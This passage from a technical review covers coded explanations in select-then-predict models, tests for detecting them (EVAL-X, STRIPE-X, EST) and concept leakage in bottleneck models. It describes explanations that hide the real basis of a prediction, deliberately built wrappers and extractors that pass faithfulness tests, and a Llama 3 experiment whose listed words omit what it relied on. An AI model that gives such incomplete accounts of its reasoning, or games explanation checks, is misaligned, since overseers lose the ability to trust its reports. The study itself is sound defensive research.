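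Azzolin and colleagues add that the third player encourages the extractor to include redundant words and words that merely correlate with the label. In Plyler and Chi's tests, models with a third player matched human rationales better than models without one on three datasets and worse on five. All these models had passed the filter for positional codes, so the comparison doesn't show how many codes the third player prevents.

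### Training the predictor on random selections

A code only works if the predictor learns it. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X prevents this by training the predictor on random selections, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being kept. These selections are independent of the label, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features were kept. The extractor then learns to select a few features from which this predictor gets the right answer, so it gains little by encoding the label in the position of a single pixel.

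In the synthetic tables, REAL-X always selected the column that determined which others mattered, but it also selected more irrelevant columns than INVASE did. On MNIST, its accuracy was 93.8%, about two percentage points below L2X's. Two radiologists ranked the rationales of four methods for 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. Jethani and colleagues also turned the idea into EVAL-X, a test for codes.

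The method requires one predictor to handle an enormous number of partial inputs. It also assumes that an input keeps its label when features are removed, which Azzolin and colleagues point out is false for counting tasks. If each node in the graph with 45 blue and 40 red nodes has a 50% chance of being removed, blue loses its majority about a third of the time, but the predictor would still have to classify those graphs as positive.

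Training the predictor on random selections does not prevent the extractor from choosing real evidence for a hidden reason either. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a long, mixed review of a book holder. An extractor that has already predicted a positive label selects only the word "nice" from the review. A predictor trained on random selections would also have learned that "nice" is favourable, so it would predict a positive label too.

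### Adding an opponent

Another group of defences trains a second extractor to exploit the code. Chang and colleagues use two extractors and a judge for each class. For the favourable class, one extractor selects words from favourable reviews and the other from unfavourable reviews. The judge is trained to identify which extractor made a selection. The first extractor is trained to make the judge more accurate, and the second is trained to make its own selections pass as favourable.

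If the first extractor selects full stops, the second can do the same, since unfavourable reviews have full stops too, and the judge can only guess. Suppose instead that the first extractor selects "delicious", which appears in 50% of favourable reviews and 5% of unfavourable ones. The second can now match it in only 5% of its reviews. In general, its best strategy is to select each word at the rate

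min(rate at which the first extractor selects it, rate at which it occurs in the other class)

The first extractor therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

Chang and colleagues conclude that their method will not degenerate. Their proof assumes that a text is an unordered collection of words, that these words occur independently of each other within each class, and that the extractors select each word independently. Real text meets none of these conditions. Azzolin and colleagues also object that the method needs more networks for each additional class and that such three-player games are notoriously hard to balance.

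*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) removes the independence assumptions and gives a quantitative guarantee. Its setup comes from the theory of interactive proofs. An extractor called Merlin selects features meant to lead the predictor, Arthur, to the right class, while a second extractor, Morgana, selects features meant to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input does not show which extractor selected the features, and Arthur may answer "don't know".

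Suppose the images show boats or islands, and all of them contain sea and sky. Merlin could use a patch of sea as a code for boats and a patch of sky as a code for islands. But Morgana can then select the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to select something that only one class contains, such as part of a boat.

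Two rates on test data measure success. Completeness is how often Arthur is right about Merlin's selections, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to mislead Arthur. If both are high, Merlin's features must have high average precision:

Pr(M) = E_y P_x[c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y)]

Here M(y) is the feature that Merlin selects from image y, and c gives the class. The formula gives the share of images x containing this feature that belong to the same class as y, averaged over y. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.9 implies at least 0.53 bits of mutual information between the class and the presence of the feature.

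This differs from the mutual information that joint training maximises. If the comma is a code, the extractor's choice of it provides a full bit of information, which joint training rewards. Precision depends instead on what the comma's presence in the review reveals, which is nothing. "Disappointed" would also get a low score if many favourable reviews contained it.

The guarantee has an exception, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with 14 hypothetical images. The first class has six images with one fish each and one image with six fruits. The second class has six images with one fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin selects a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two images with six objects, which are also the only ones in which Morgana can mislead Arthur. But each fish appears once in each class, so the average precision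 is 0.5, no better than chance.

The first theorem therefore covers only part of the data. If the best possible Arthur fails on a share ε of the images against the best possible Morgana, Merlin's features determine the class perfectly on some set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the images. In the example, ε is 1/7, and the set consists of the 12 uncrowded images. Another theorem covers all the data, but it depends on how unevenly the two classes concentrate their features, which is hard to calculate for complex datasets. The theory so far handles only two classes, and the experiments used two small datasets. The measured soundness also depends on Morgana's skill, since a weak Morgana may overlook a selection that would have misled Arthur.

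Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the extractor can create a correlation between a piece of text and the label even if the two are unrelated in the original data, which helps to explain how codes could begin. Suppose 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews all contain the word "it", and early in training the extractor happens to select "it" from 30 favourable and 10 unfavourable ones. Among the texts that reach the predictor, "it" now goes with a favourable label 75% of the time. If the predictor learns this, the extractor can reduce the loss by selecting "it" more often from favourable reviews, and the word becomes a code for the favourable label.

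Their defence also uses an opponent, which searches the whole input for a selection that would make the predictor output a different class. Training then pushes the predictor to be as uncertain as possible about that selection, much as Arthur learns to answer "don't know". The method significantly outperformed other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets. It assumes that the real evidence for a class appears more often in inputs of that class. Azzolin and colleagues consider this reasonable for text but doubt that it holds for all graphs. For example, if the label depends on whether a graph has more red or blue nodes, graphs of either class can contain the same group of red nodes.

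## Whether faithfulness tests catch coded explanations

A coded explanation can leave accuracy unchanged, so detecting one requires a separate test. Most faithfulness tests measure either necessity, by deleting the explanation, or sufficiency, by changing the rest of the input. Sufficiency tests may delete the rest, delete random words or edges from it, or replace it with the corresponding part of another input.

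### Deleting the explanation or everything else

For text, the usual scores come from ERASER, the collection of datasets by DeYoung and colleagues. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the text without it. The scores are

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that "The acting is dull, and the plot is worse." is unfavourable, and its rationale is "dull" and "worse". If the probability is 0.4 when those words are removed and 0.8 when only those words are kept, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

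Now suppose the model uses the comma as its code for unfavourable reviews. When the test runs the model on the comma alone, the extractor can pass on only the comma. The predictor again returns 0.9, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. When the test deletes the comma, the extractor cannot send the code. If it passes on nothing and the predictor returns 0.5, comprehensiveness is 0.4. The comma scores about as well as the real evidence because the predictor needs only the code.

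DeYoung and colleagues reported these scores for post hoc methods but not for select-then-predict models, which they considered "inherently faithful". They noted that this view assumes the extractor and predictor are independent, but joint training lets the two adapt to each other.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the scores are also easy to raise without improving the explanations. A review missing its key words (the rationale) looks different from a normal review, and so does the rationale alone. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell the three apart and combined it with an ordinary classifier. The combined model returns the classifier's own prediction for a normal review, complete confidence in the predicted class for a rationale alone, and zero confidence in that class for a review without its rationale.

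On film reviews, the wrapper left the predictions and highlighted words unchanged but raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random. Without the wrapper, the best method, LIME, scored 0.38. Such a wrapper would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that the scores depend on how a model handles fragments it never receives in normal use.

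### Scoring with a separately trained predictor

One response is to train a new model on the altered inputs so that they are familiar to it. ROAR, for example, retrains a model on inputs with the explanation masked. Jethani and colleagues object that a model retrained on an extractor's selections can learn the extractor's code.

EVAL-X, the test proposed with REAL-X, trains a predictor on random selections, as REAL-X does, and then measures how accurately it predicts the label from the extractor's selections. This predictor was not trained on the extractor's code, so its accuracy should drop if the selections contain little evidence. On MNIST, L2X's one-pixel selections gave 96.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 11.4% with EVAL-X, which is about chance. INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%, and REAL-X only from 93.8% to 86.7%. REAL-X has an advantage in this test because its own predictor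 is trained the same way.

EVAL-X is less sensitive when an explanation omits only part of the reasoning behind a prediction. In one of the synthetic tables where L2X usually left out the column that determined which others mattered, L2X's accuracy was slightly higher with EVAL-X (68.4%) than with its own predictor (67.1%), so the score did not reveal the omission.

Hsia and colleagues found a way to pass EVAL-X deliberately. Their extractor gets a prediction from the full film review, then selects the review's words that are most typical of the predicted class. Accuracy was 92.5% with the extractor's own predictor. With EVAL-X, it was 83.7% for ten selected words and 92.4% for a hundred. They treated a drop of more than ten percentage points as a sign of a code, so EVAL-X missed this one. Someone with access to the EVAL-X predictor can do even better by searching for a single word that makes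 it output the desired class.

These words do favour the predicted class, so EVAL-X is right that they are evidence, but the extractor chose them only after the decision.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. Let v be a set of input positions, a the values found there, and E_v an indicator that is 1 if the extractor selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. An explanation method is encoding if, for some explanations that actually occur, the label y still depends on E_v once the values are known. In that case

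P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

Suppose half of all reviews that contain a comma are unfavourable, but all the reviews in which the extractor selects the comma are unfavourable. The two probabilities are then 1 and 0.5, so the comma is a code. The definition also covers real evidence that the extractor selects for a hidden reason. If 80% of reviews containing "disappointed" are unfavourable, but the extractor selects the word only after classifying the review as unfavourable, the probabilities might be 1 and 0.8.

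An explanation that always shows the same parts of the input is never encoding, because its choice of parts carries no information. To avoid encoding, an explanation that varies has to show every informative part of the input that affected the choice, which is a demanding standard. For example, if the extractor reads the words around "good" before deciding whether to select it, and those words help predict the label, the explanation has to show them too.

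Puli and colleagues then ask which tests can detect encoding. A test detects encoding weakly if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. A test detects encoding strongly if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. The difference matters when a limit on explanation length makes the best possible score impossible to achieve.

Their example uses three fair coin tosses, a, b and c, each recorded as 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The coded explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. The troponin example has the same structure, with a blood test determining which scan to consult.

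ROAR and a related score, which Puli and colleagues call FRESH after Jain and colleagues' method, check how well the remaining features predict the label. Once a is removed from a case where c is 1, b and c don't help predict the label. This gives the coded explanation the best possible score, so neither test detects encoding even weakly.

EVAL-X does detect it weakly. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability it gives the true label, so values closer to zero are better. But it is not a strong detector, so Puli and colleagues add a penalty:

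STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the values shown. It is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding, and α sets the size of the penalty. Applying the formulas to the coin example, with α = 20, the value used in the paper's experiments, gives these scores:

| Shown to the user | Encoding? | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
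| a, b and c | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| c only | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| a if c is 1, otherwise b | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |

EVAL-X scores the coded explanation higher than showing c alone, while STRIPE-X scores it lower. With two equally common classes, guessing scores −0.69 and no non-encoding explanation can score lower, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 indicates a code. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, STRIPE-X scores the non-encoding one higher if α is large enough. The α required depends on the pair, so a faint code could still go undetected at a fixed value such as 20.

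The test used images made of four patches, two showing a colour and two showing a cat or dog. The colour determined which animal set the label. On STRIPE-X, where higher scores are better, three kinds of coded explanation scored −0.87, −1.30 and −5.95, all below the two non-encoding explanations, which scored −0.38 and −0.61. EVAL-X gave two of the coded explanations −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave the weaker non-encoding explanation.

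When REAL-X could select only one patch in the experiment, it chose the relevant animal and left out the colour for every image. Training the predictor on random selections therefore does not prevent this kind of code under a tight length limit.

Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to judge invented reviews and list all the words it had relied on. A typical review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The second sentence determined which adjective applied to the film, but in more than 70% of cases the model listed that adjective and left out the second sentence. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

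STRIPE-X has to estimate all its probabilities with trained models, and poor estimates can make a sound explanation look coded or a coded one look sound. It also needs a predictor trained on random parts of the input, which Azzolin and colleagues consider impractical for counting tasks on graphs.

### Graph explanations and random subgraphs

*BAGEL* (2022) adapts ERASER's two scores to graphs, where an explanation is a set of nodes or edges. Deletion causes the same problem with graphs as with text. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a graph for which the sufficiency score ranked an explanation with no information about the label above the correct one. The paper's alternative scores, which are computed by deleting edges at random, ranked the two correctly.

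A score also means little without a baseline. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen et al., 2023) compared the explanations of four self-explainable graph networks, three of which used prototypes, with random subgraphs of the same size. Fourteen combinations of network and dataset remain after excluding two in which the network classified poorly. In seven of the 14, deleting the explanation affected the predictions no more than deleting a random subgraph did. In three of the 14, keeping only the explanation preserved the predictions no better than keeping only a random subgraph.

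One prototype network classified every graph in a synthetic dataset correctly. Deleting its explanations changed 1% of the predictions, while deleting random subgraphs changed 50%. Another network's explanations scored a perfect 0.00 on a measure of unfaithfulness, but so did random subgraphs. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and Christiansen and colleagues call their results preliminary. They suggest that a prototype network may be faithful to its prototypes but lose that faithfulness when it translates them into nodes and edges, much as ProtoPNet's highlighted rectangles can misplace the source of a similarity score.

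An explanation that is sufficient by itself can still fail a broader test. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) scores explanations by the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. It defines trivial explanations as the smallest subgraphs that produce the original prediction when the model runs on them alone, and proves that for some tasks these explanations score zero.

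### Explanations that are false by design

Steve Azzolin and others argued in *Reconsidering Faithfulness* that faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable, since an explanation can score well on one and badly on another. In the 2026 paper, Azzolin and colleagues tested the metrics on the networks in which they had planted coded explanations. The nodes these explanations highlight, such as punctuation in a text or background pixels around a digit, carry little or no information about the label.

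For each graph, an imagined auditor tries up to 50 changes to the part outside the explanation, and rejects the explanation if any change alters the prediction or makes it very uncertain. For tests that change the explanation itself, the auditor rejects it if any change leaves the prediction intact. The table gives the rejection rate, which is the share of explanations rejected, as a range over three networks (SMGNN, GSAT and DIR). All of these explanations are false, so a perfect test would reject 100%. The last column is for EST, the paper's own metric.

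| Data | Delete the rest | Delete the explanation | Delete random edges in the rest | Swap the rest | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Short texts | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

The coloured graphs show why the older tests fail. One graph has 45 red nodes, 40 blue, one green and one violet, and the network signals the red majority by highlighting the green node. Deleting edges has no effect, because only the colours matter. The swap test replaces everything but the green node with the rest of another graph that has the same label, so red stays in the majority. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and the extractor in the paper's example treats this tie like a red majority and selects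 the green node again. Deleting the green node disrupts the prediction, so the explanation also passes as necessary. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests are unsuitable for finding codes, because the predictor does depend on the code.

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, keeps the explanation R and looks for the worst result among all the graphs G′ that lie between R and the full graph G:

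EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), where R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

The distance d measures how much the output changes. There are too many such graphs to try them all, so EST keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of 50%, does the same for the remaining edges, runs the model and repeats. In the example, blue gains the majority in about a quarter of these attempts, so 50 attempts would almost certainly expose the code. With 60 red nodes and 25 blue, blue would gain the majority in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. This probably explains why EST rejects only about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs. With more attempts, its rejection rate for one network rose to about 65%, while the other tests either did not improve or levelled off at about 17%.

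A test could also get a high rejection rate by rejecting everything. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight all the evidence, such as every red node in a graph with a red majority. Deleting other nodes then cannot change the answer, so a good sufficiency test should reject almost none of these explanations. EST rejected 1% on the coloured graphs and 1–7% on the digits. The swap test rejected 76–93% and 35–86% respectively, so its 99% rejection rate on false explanations of digits is poor evidence that it can detect a code.

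EST also gave plausible results for networks that nobody had manipulated. It rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations for digits, which highlighted the background, and 2.4% of GSAT's, which highlighted the digit. On the coloured graphs, GSAT's explanations were roughly one red node for a red majority and one blue node for a blue majority, which looks sensible but is still a code. In one training run, EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, while a test that deletes everything outside the explanation rejected 0.9% and a test that deletes random edges rejected none.

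If EST could try every possible G′, it would accept an explanation only if no deletion outside the explanation changed the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether an explanation that meets this standard and contains nothing superfluous can still be a code.

EST is known to miss superfluous parts of an explanation. GSAT highlighted every node in the short texts, and EST rejected none of those explanations, though they don't show which words mattered. EST can also reject a sound explanation, since the model may change its prediction merely because a thinned-out graph is unlike its training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms to miss fewer false explanations.

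EST can also miss a hidden influence because it only deletes parts of the input. In another experiment, each digit image had two corners coloured to match its class, and networks were trained to highlight only the digit. Swapping in the colours of other classes cut SMGNN's accuracy from 100% to 0.1%, so the hidden colours affected nearly every prediction. EST rejected only 51% of SMGNN's explanations.

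## Concept bottlenecks: how extra information passes through named concepts, and whether it does harm

A concept bottleneck model gives each named concept a numerical value, which can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest. In a select-then-predict model, extra information can reach the predictor through the choice of which parts of the input to select. A concept bottleneck model makes no such choice because it shows the same list of concepts for every input.

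### Predicting the concepts first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version, reviving an idea from earlier work on recognising faces and animals. People choose the concepts and label them in the training data, whereas a SENN learns its own unnamed concepts. The extractor e predicts a value for each concept, and the predictor g computes the final prediction from those values alone.

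Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was identifying the bird species in the CUB photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The attribute labels for individual photographs were noisy, so the researchers gave every photograph of a species the attributes that most of them had.

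They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training teaches e to predict the true concepts and teaches g to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only after training.
- Sequential training teaches e first, in the same way, and then teaches g to predict the label from e's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising L_y(g(e(x)), y) + λ Σ L_c(eⱼ(x), cⱼ), where L_y is the error in the label, L_c is the error in a concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

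As λ approaches zero, joint training produces an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out a different weakness in independent training. The predictor learns from true concepts but then has to use predicted ones, which contain errors.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several forms of concept values. A soft value is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for "black wings", and a hard value rounds this to 1 or 0. A third method randomly draws sets of 1s and 0s using the predicted probabilities, runs g on each set and averages the results.

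The table gives Koh and colleagues' results. The knee error is a typical distance from the true grade.

| Training | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost on the bird task. Concept labels also seem to matter. Reading the ten knee concepts out of a trained SENN gave a typical error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottlenecks.

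The main attraction of the design is that a person can intervene on the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the network has wrongly predicted a bone spur can correct that value and let g recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true labels, and correcting two concepts lowered the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained network did best when they corrected all ten concepts, since its predictor had learned from true values. But in a jointly trained network with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because its predictor had come to depend on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

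### What a concept value can carry

Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "wings spread", which is true of half the photographs of each species. The true value gives no help. But the network could learn these soft values:

| Photograph | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Crow, wings spread | 1 | 0.9 |
| Raven, wings spread | 1 | 0.8 |
| Raven, wings folded | 0 | 0.2 |
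| Crow, wings folded | 0 | 0.1 |

Every concept prediction is correct after rounding. But g can identify every bird from the unrounded values, because 0.1 and 0.9 mean "crow" and 0.2 and 0.8 mean "raven". A user who sees "wings spread: 0.9" learns nothing about why the network predicted "crow".

Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the predicted value and Y the label. Task leakage means that the predicted value contains more information about the label than the true value does:

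I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Inter-concept leakage means that the predicted value of one concept contains extra information about a different concept:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where i ≠ j

For instance, the value for wing colour might reveal the shape of the bill. The inequality can hold only if the two concepts are different, since nothing can contain more information about Cᵢ than Cᵢ itself.

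Joint training encourages task leakage, because any extra information about the label lowers L_y. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs when the extractor is trained without task labels. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so the true concepts allowed only 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the extractor on the concepts alone, froze it, and then trained a predictor on its soft values, which reached 69% accuracy.

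This works because a soft value depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance varies even among images that are clearly not a 4. The value for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images differ. That position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a less extreme case than irrelevant concepts, in which the concepts were relevant but incomplete. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no facts, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The network had concepts for only two of the facts. If those two agree, they determine the label; otherwise the third fact does. Knowing only the first two allows at most 75% accuracy, and a network trained on their true values reached exactly that. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% because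 its two concept values also carried information about the third fact.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same on real X-rays. For each of the ten concepts, they trained a knee network with only that concept and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value.

| Network | Knee grade error with one concept | With all ten |
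|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained network did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so the single number must have carried a good deal of information besides its concept. The other two networks performed close to the level that the true concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that makes a bottleneck work as intended.

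They also used post hoc methods to map which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. They acknowledged that such maps may be unsuited to this use. Another possible explanation is that every photograph of a species is labelled with the same attributes, even when the legs are hidden, so a network can predict leg colour from anything that identifies the species.

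### Measuring leakage

Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images, changing only λ. Both networks predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. When each network's label predictor was given the true concept values, the one trained with λ = 0.1 did as well as a predictor trained on true values, but the one trained with λ = 0.01 fell short by 67 percentage points.

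If correcting the concepts makes a network less accurate, Parisini and colleagues argue, leakage has certainly occurred. But the reverse does not follow, and a network can respond well to corrections and still leak. They therefore proposed scores based on the definitions above. The task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

For the crows and ravens, the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A second score measures leakage between concepts in a similar way. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the average task score and the shortfall after corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

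These scores measure one or two concepts at a time, so they can miss information that appears only when the predictor combines several values. Suppose two concept values each look like a coin toss, but they match for every crow and differ for every raven. Each value alone scores zero, although together they identify the species.

*GlanceNets* (2022) proposes a design meant to be leak-proof and uses the odd-or-even experiment to measure leakage. The extractor learns its two concepts from images of 4s and 5s. A classifier then uses only the extractor's output to label the other digits as odd or even, and any accuracy above 50% counts as leakage.

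### Removing leakage and what it costs

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two usual remedies: training the parts separately and using hard values. Separate training removes the incentive to leak, but some leakage remains when the values are soft, as the 69% result shows. Raising λ in joint training also helps up to a point. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and above a λ of about 10 the network either learned the task badly or began to leak more again.

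Parisini and colleagues regard independently trained networks with hard values as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues, who are less optimistic, divided the space of possible images with random planes, treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a meaningless concept, and used these concepts to predict whether the image's digit was odd or even. With hard values, one concept gave 56% accuracy and 100 gave 78%. With soft values, 100 concepts gave 92%.

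The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. If each concept records which side of a particular plane an image falls on, a hundred answers locate the image fairly well. The true answers do this as well as the predicted ones, so nothing has leaked in Parisini and colleagues' sense. But a long list of yes-or-no concepts can still identify an input without any reader of the list noticing.

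Rounding can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that a network reached 99.5% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with soft values and 48.6% with hard ones.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it does not forbid the unit from containing anything else. In principle a single unit could encode the entire image. Their remedy adds a penalty on

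I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

where Zⱼ is the unit for concept j and X is the input. This is the information that the unit contains about the input once the true concept is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The network also adds random noise to each unit, which makes small deviations from the target hard to use. In the crow example, both kinds of photograph with spread wings would be pulled towards the same value.

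To measure the effect, the researchers left some image properties off the concept list and estimated how much the units reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the listed concepts already did. The table compares an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck with their strictest version. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strictest | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, strictest |
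|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

On MPI3D, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape. The ordinary network was 99.9% accurate, almost entirely because of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop to 24.9% without leakage is not a defect, because the listed concepts can't support higher accuracy. They are right about the concepts, but few people would choose to use a classifier with such low accuracy.

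The penalty worked far less well on photographs. It barely reduced the extra information on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult for such varied images. The penalty did improve interventions, though. Correcting many concepts could make the ordinary bottleneck less accurate, while networks with a weak or moderate penalty responded best to partial corrections. On CUB, the network with the weakest penalty reached 78.3% accuracy, slightly higher than the ordinary bottleneck.

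### Side channels

Some designs let the extra information through openly. A side channel is a path by which information reaches the predictor without passing through the named concepts, so the prediction becomes

f(x) = g(e(x), r(x))

where r(x) is a set of unnamed values, often called the residual. Networks with such a channel are known as hybrid concept bottlenecks. The hope is that the side channel will carry whatever the concept list lacks, so that the named units have no need to.

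Koh and colleagues suggested adding a side channel when the list of concepts is incomplete, but warned that it would interfere with corrections. If the side channel also carries information about wing colour, the predictor can use that instead of the named concept, and correcting the concept's value may not change the prediction.

In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with three facts, adding an unnamed unit for the missing third fact also failed to keep information about that fact out of the two named units. The unnamed unit did not reliably learn the fact.

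Concept embedding models mix the two routes. For each concept, they compute two lists of numbers from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blend them according to the concept's probability. Correcting the concept selects one of the lists, but either list can still contain other information from the input. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on MPI3D, these models removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about the unlisted property, compared with 35.0% for a network with no concepts.

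### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate, and people who need accurate predictions will not use it.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts and compared two networks. One was an independently trained bottleneck with as little leakage as possible. The other was a hybrid with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 named ones, trained with an additional loss.

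| | Strict bottleneck | Hybrid with 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept prediction score (50 is guessing) | 93.90 | 93.65 |

The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the strict network and the species far better. It also gained more from corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict network with all 22 concepts corrected.

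Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is the sufficiency of the residual:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here R is the residual and C is the full set of true concepts. The residual should contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label and missing from the concepts. This differs from the sufficiency of an explanation because it requires the missing information to be available outside the concepts.

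The second condition is localisation:

I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all concepts except i. The right side is what the true concept adds to the others, and the left side is what its named unit adds to everything else the predictor receives. If the side channel already contains the wing colour, the named unit for wing colour adds nothing, and the condition fails.

The additional loss in the hybrid encourages the first condition:

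L_int = average of L_y(g(c, r(x)), y)

Each training step replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values c, keeps the residual, and updates the network to predict the label from both. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss maximises the information in the residual, provided that corrections affect only the named part and g is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it tends to follow anyway, because using the true concepts where they are supplied is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

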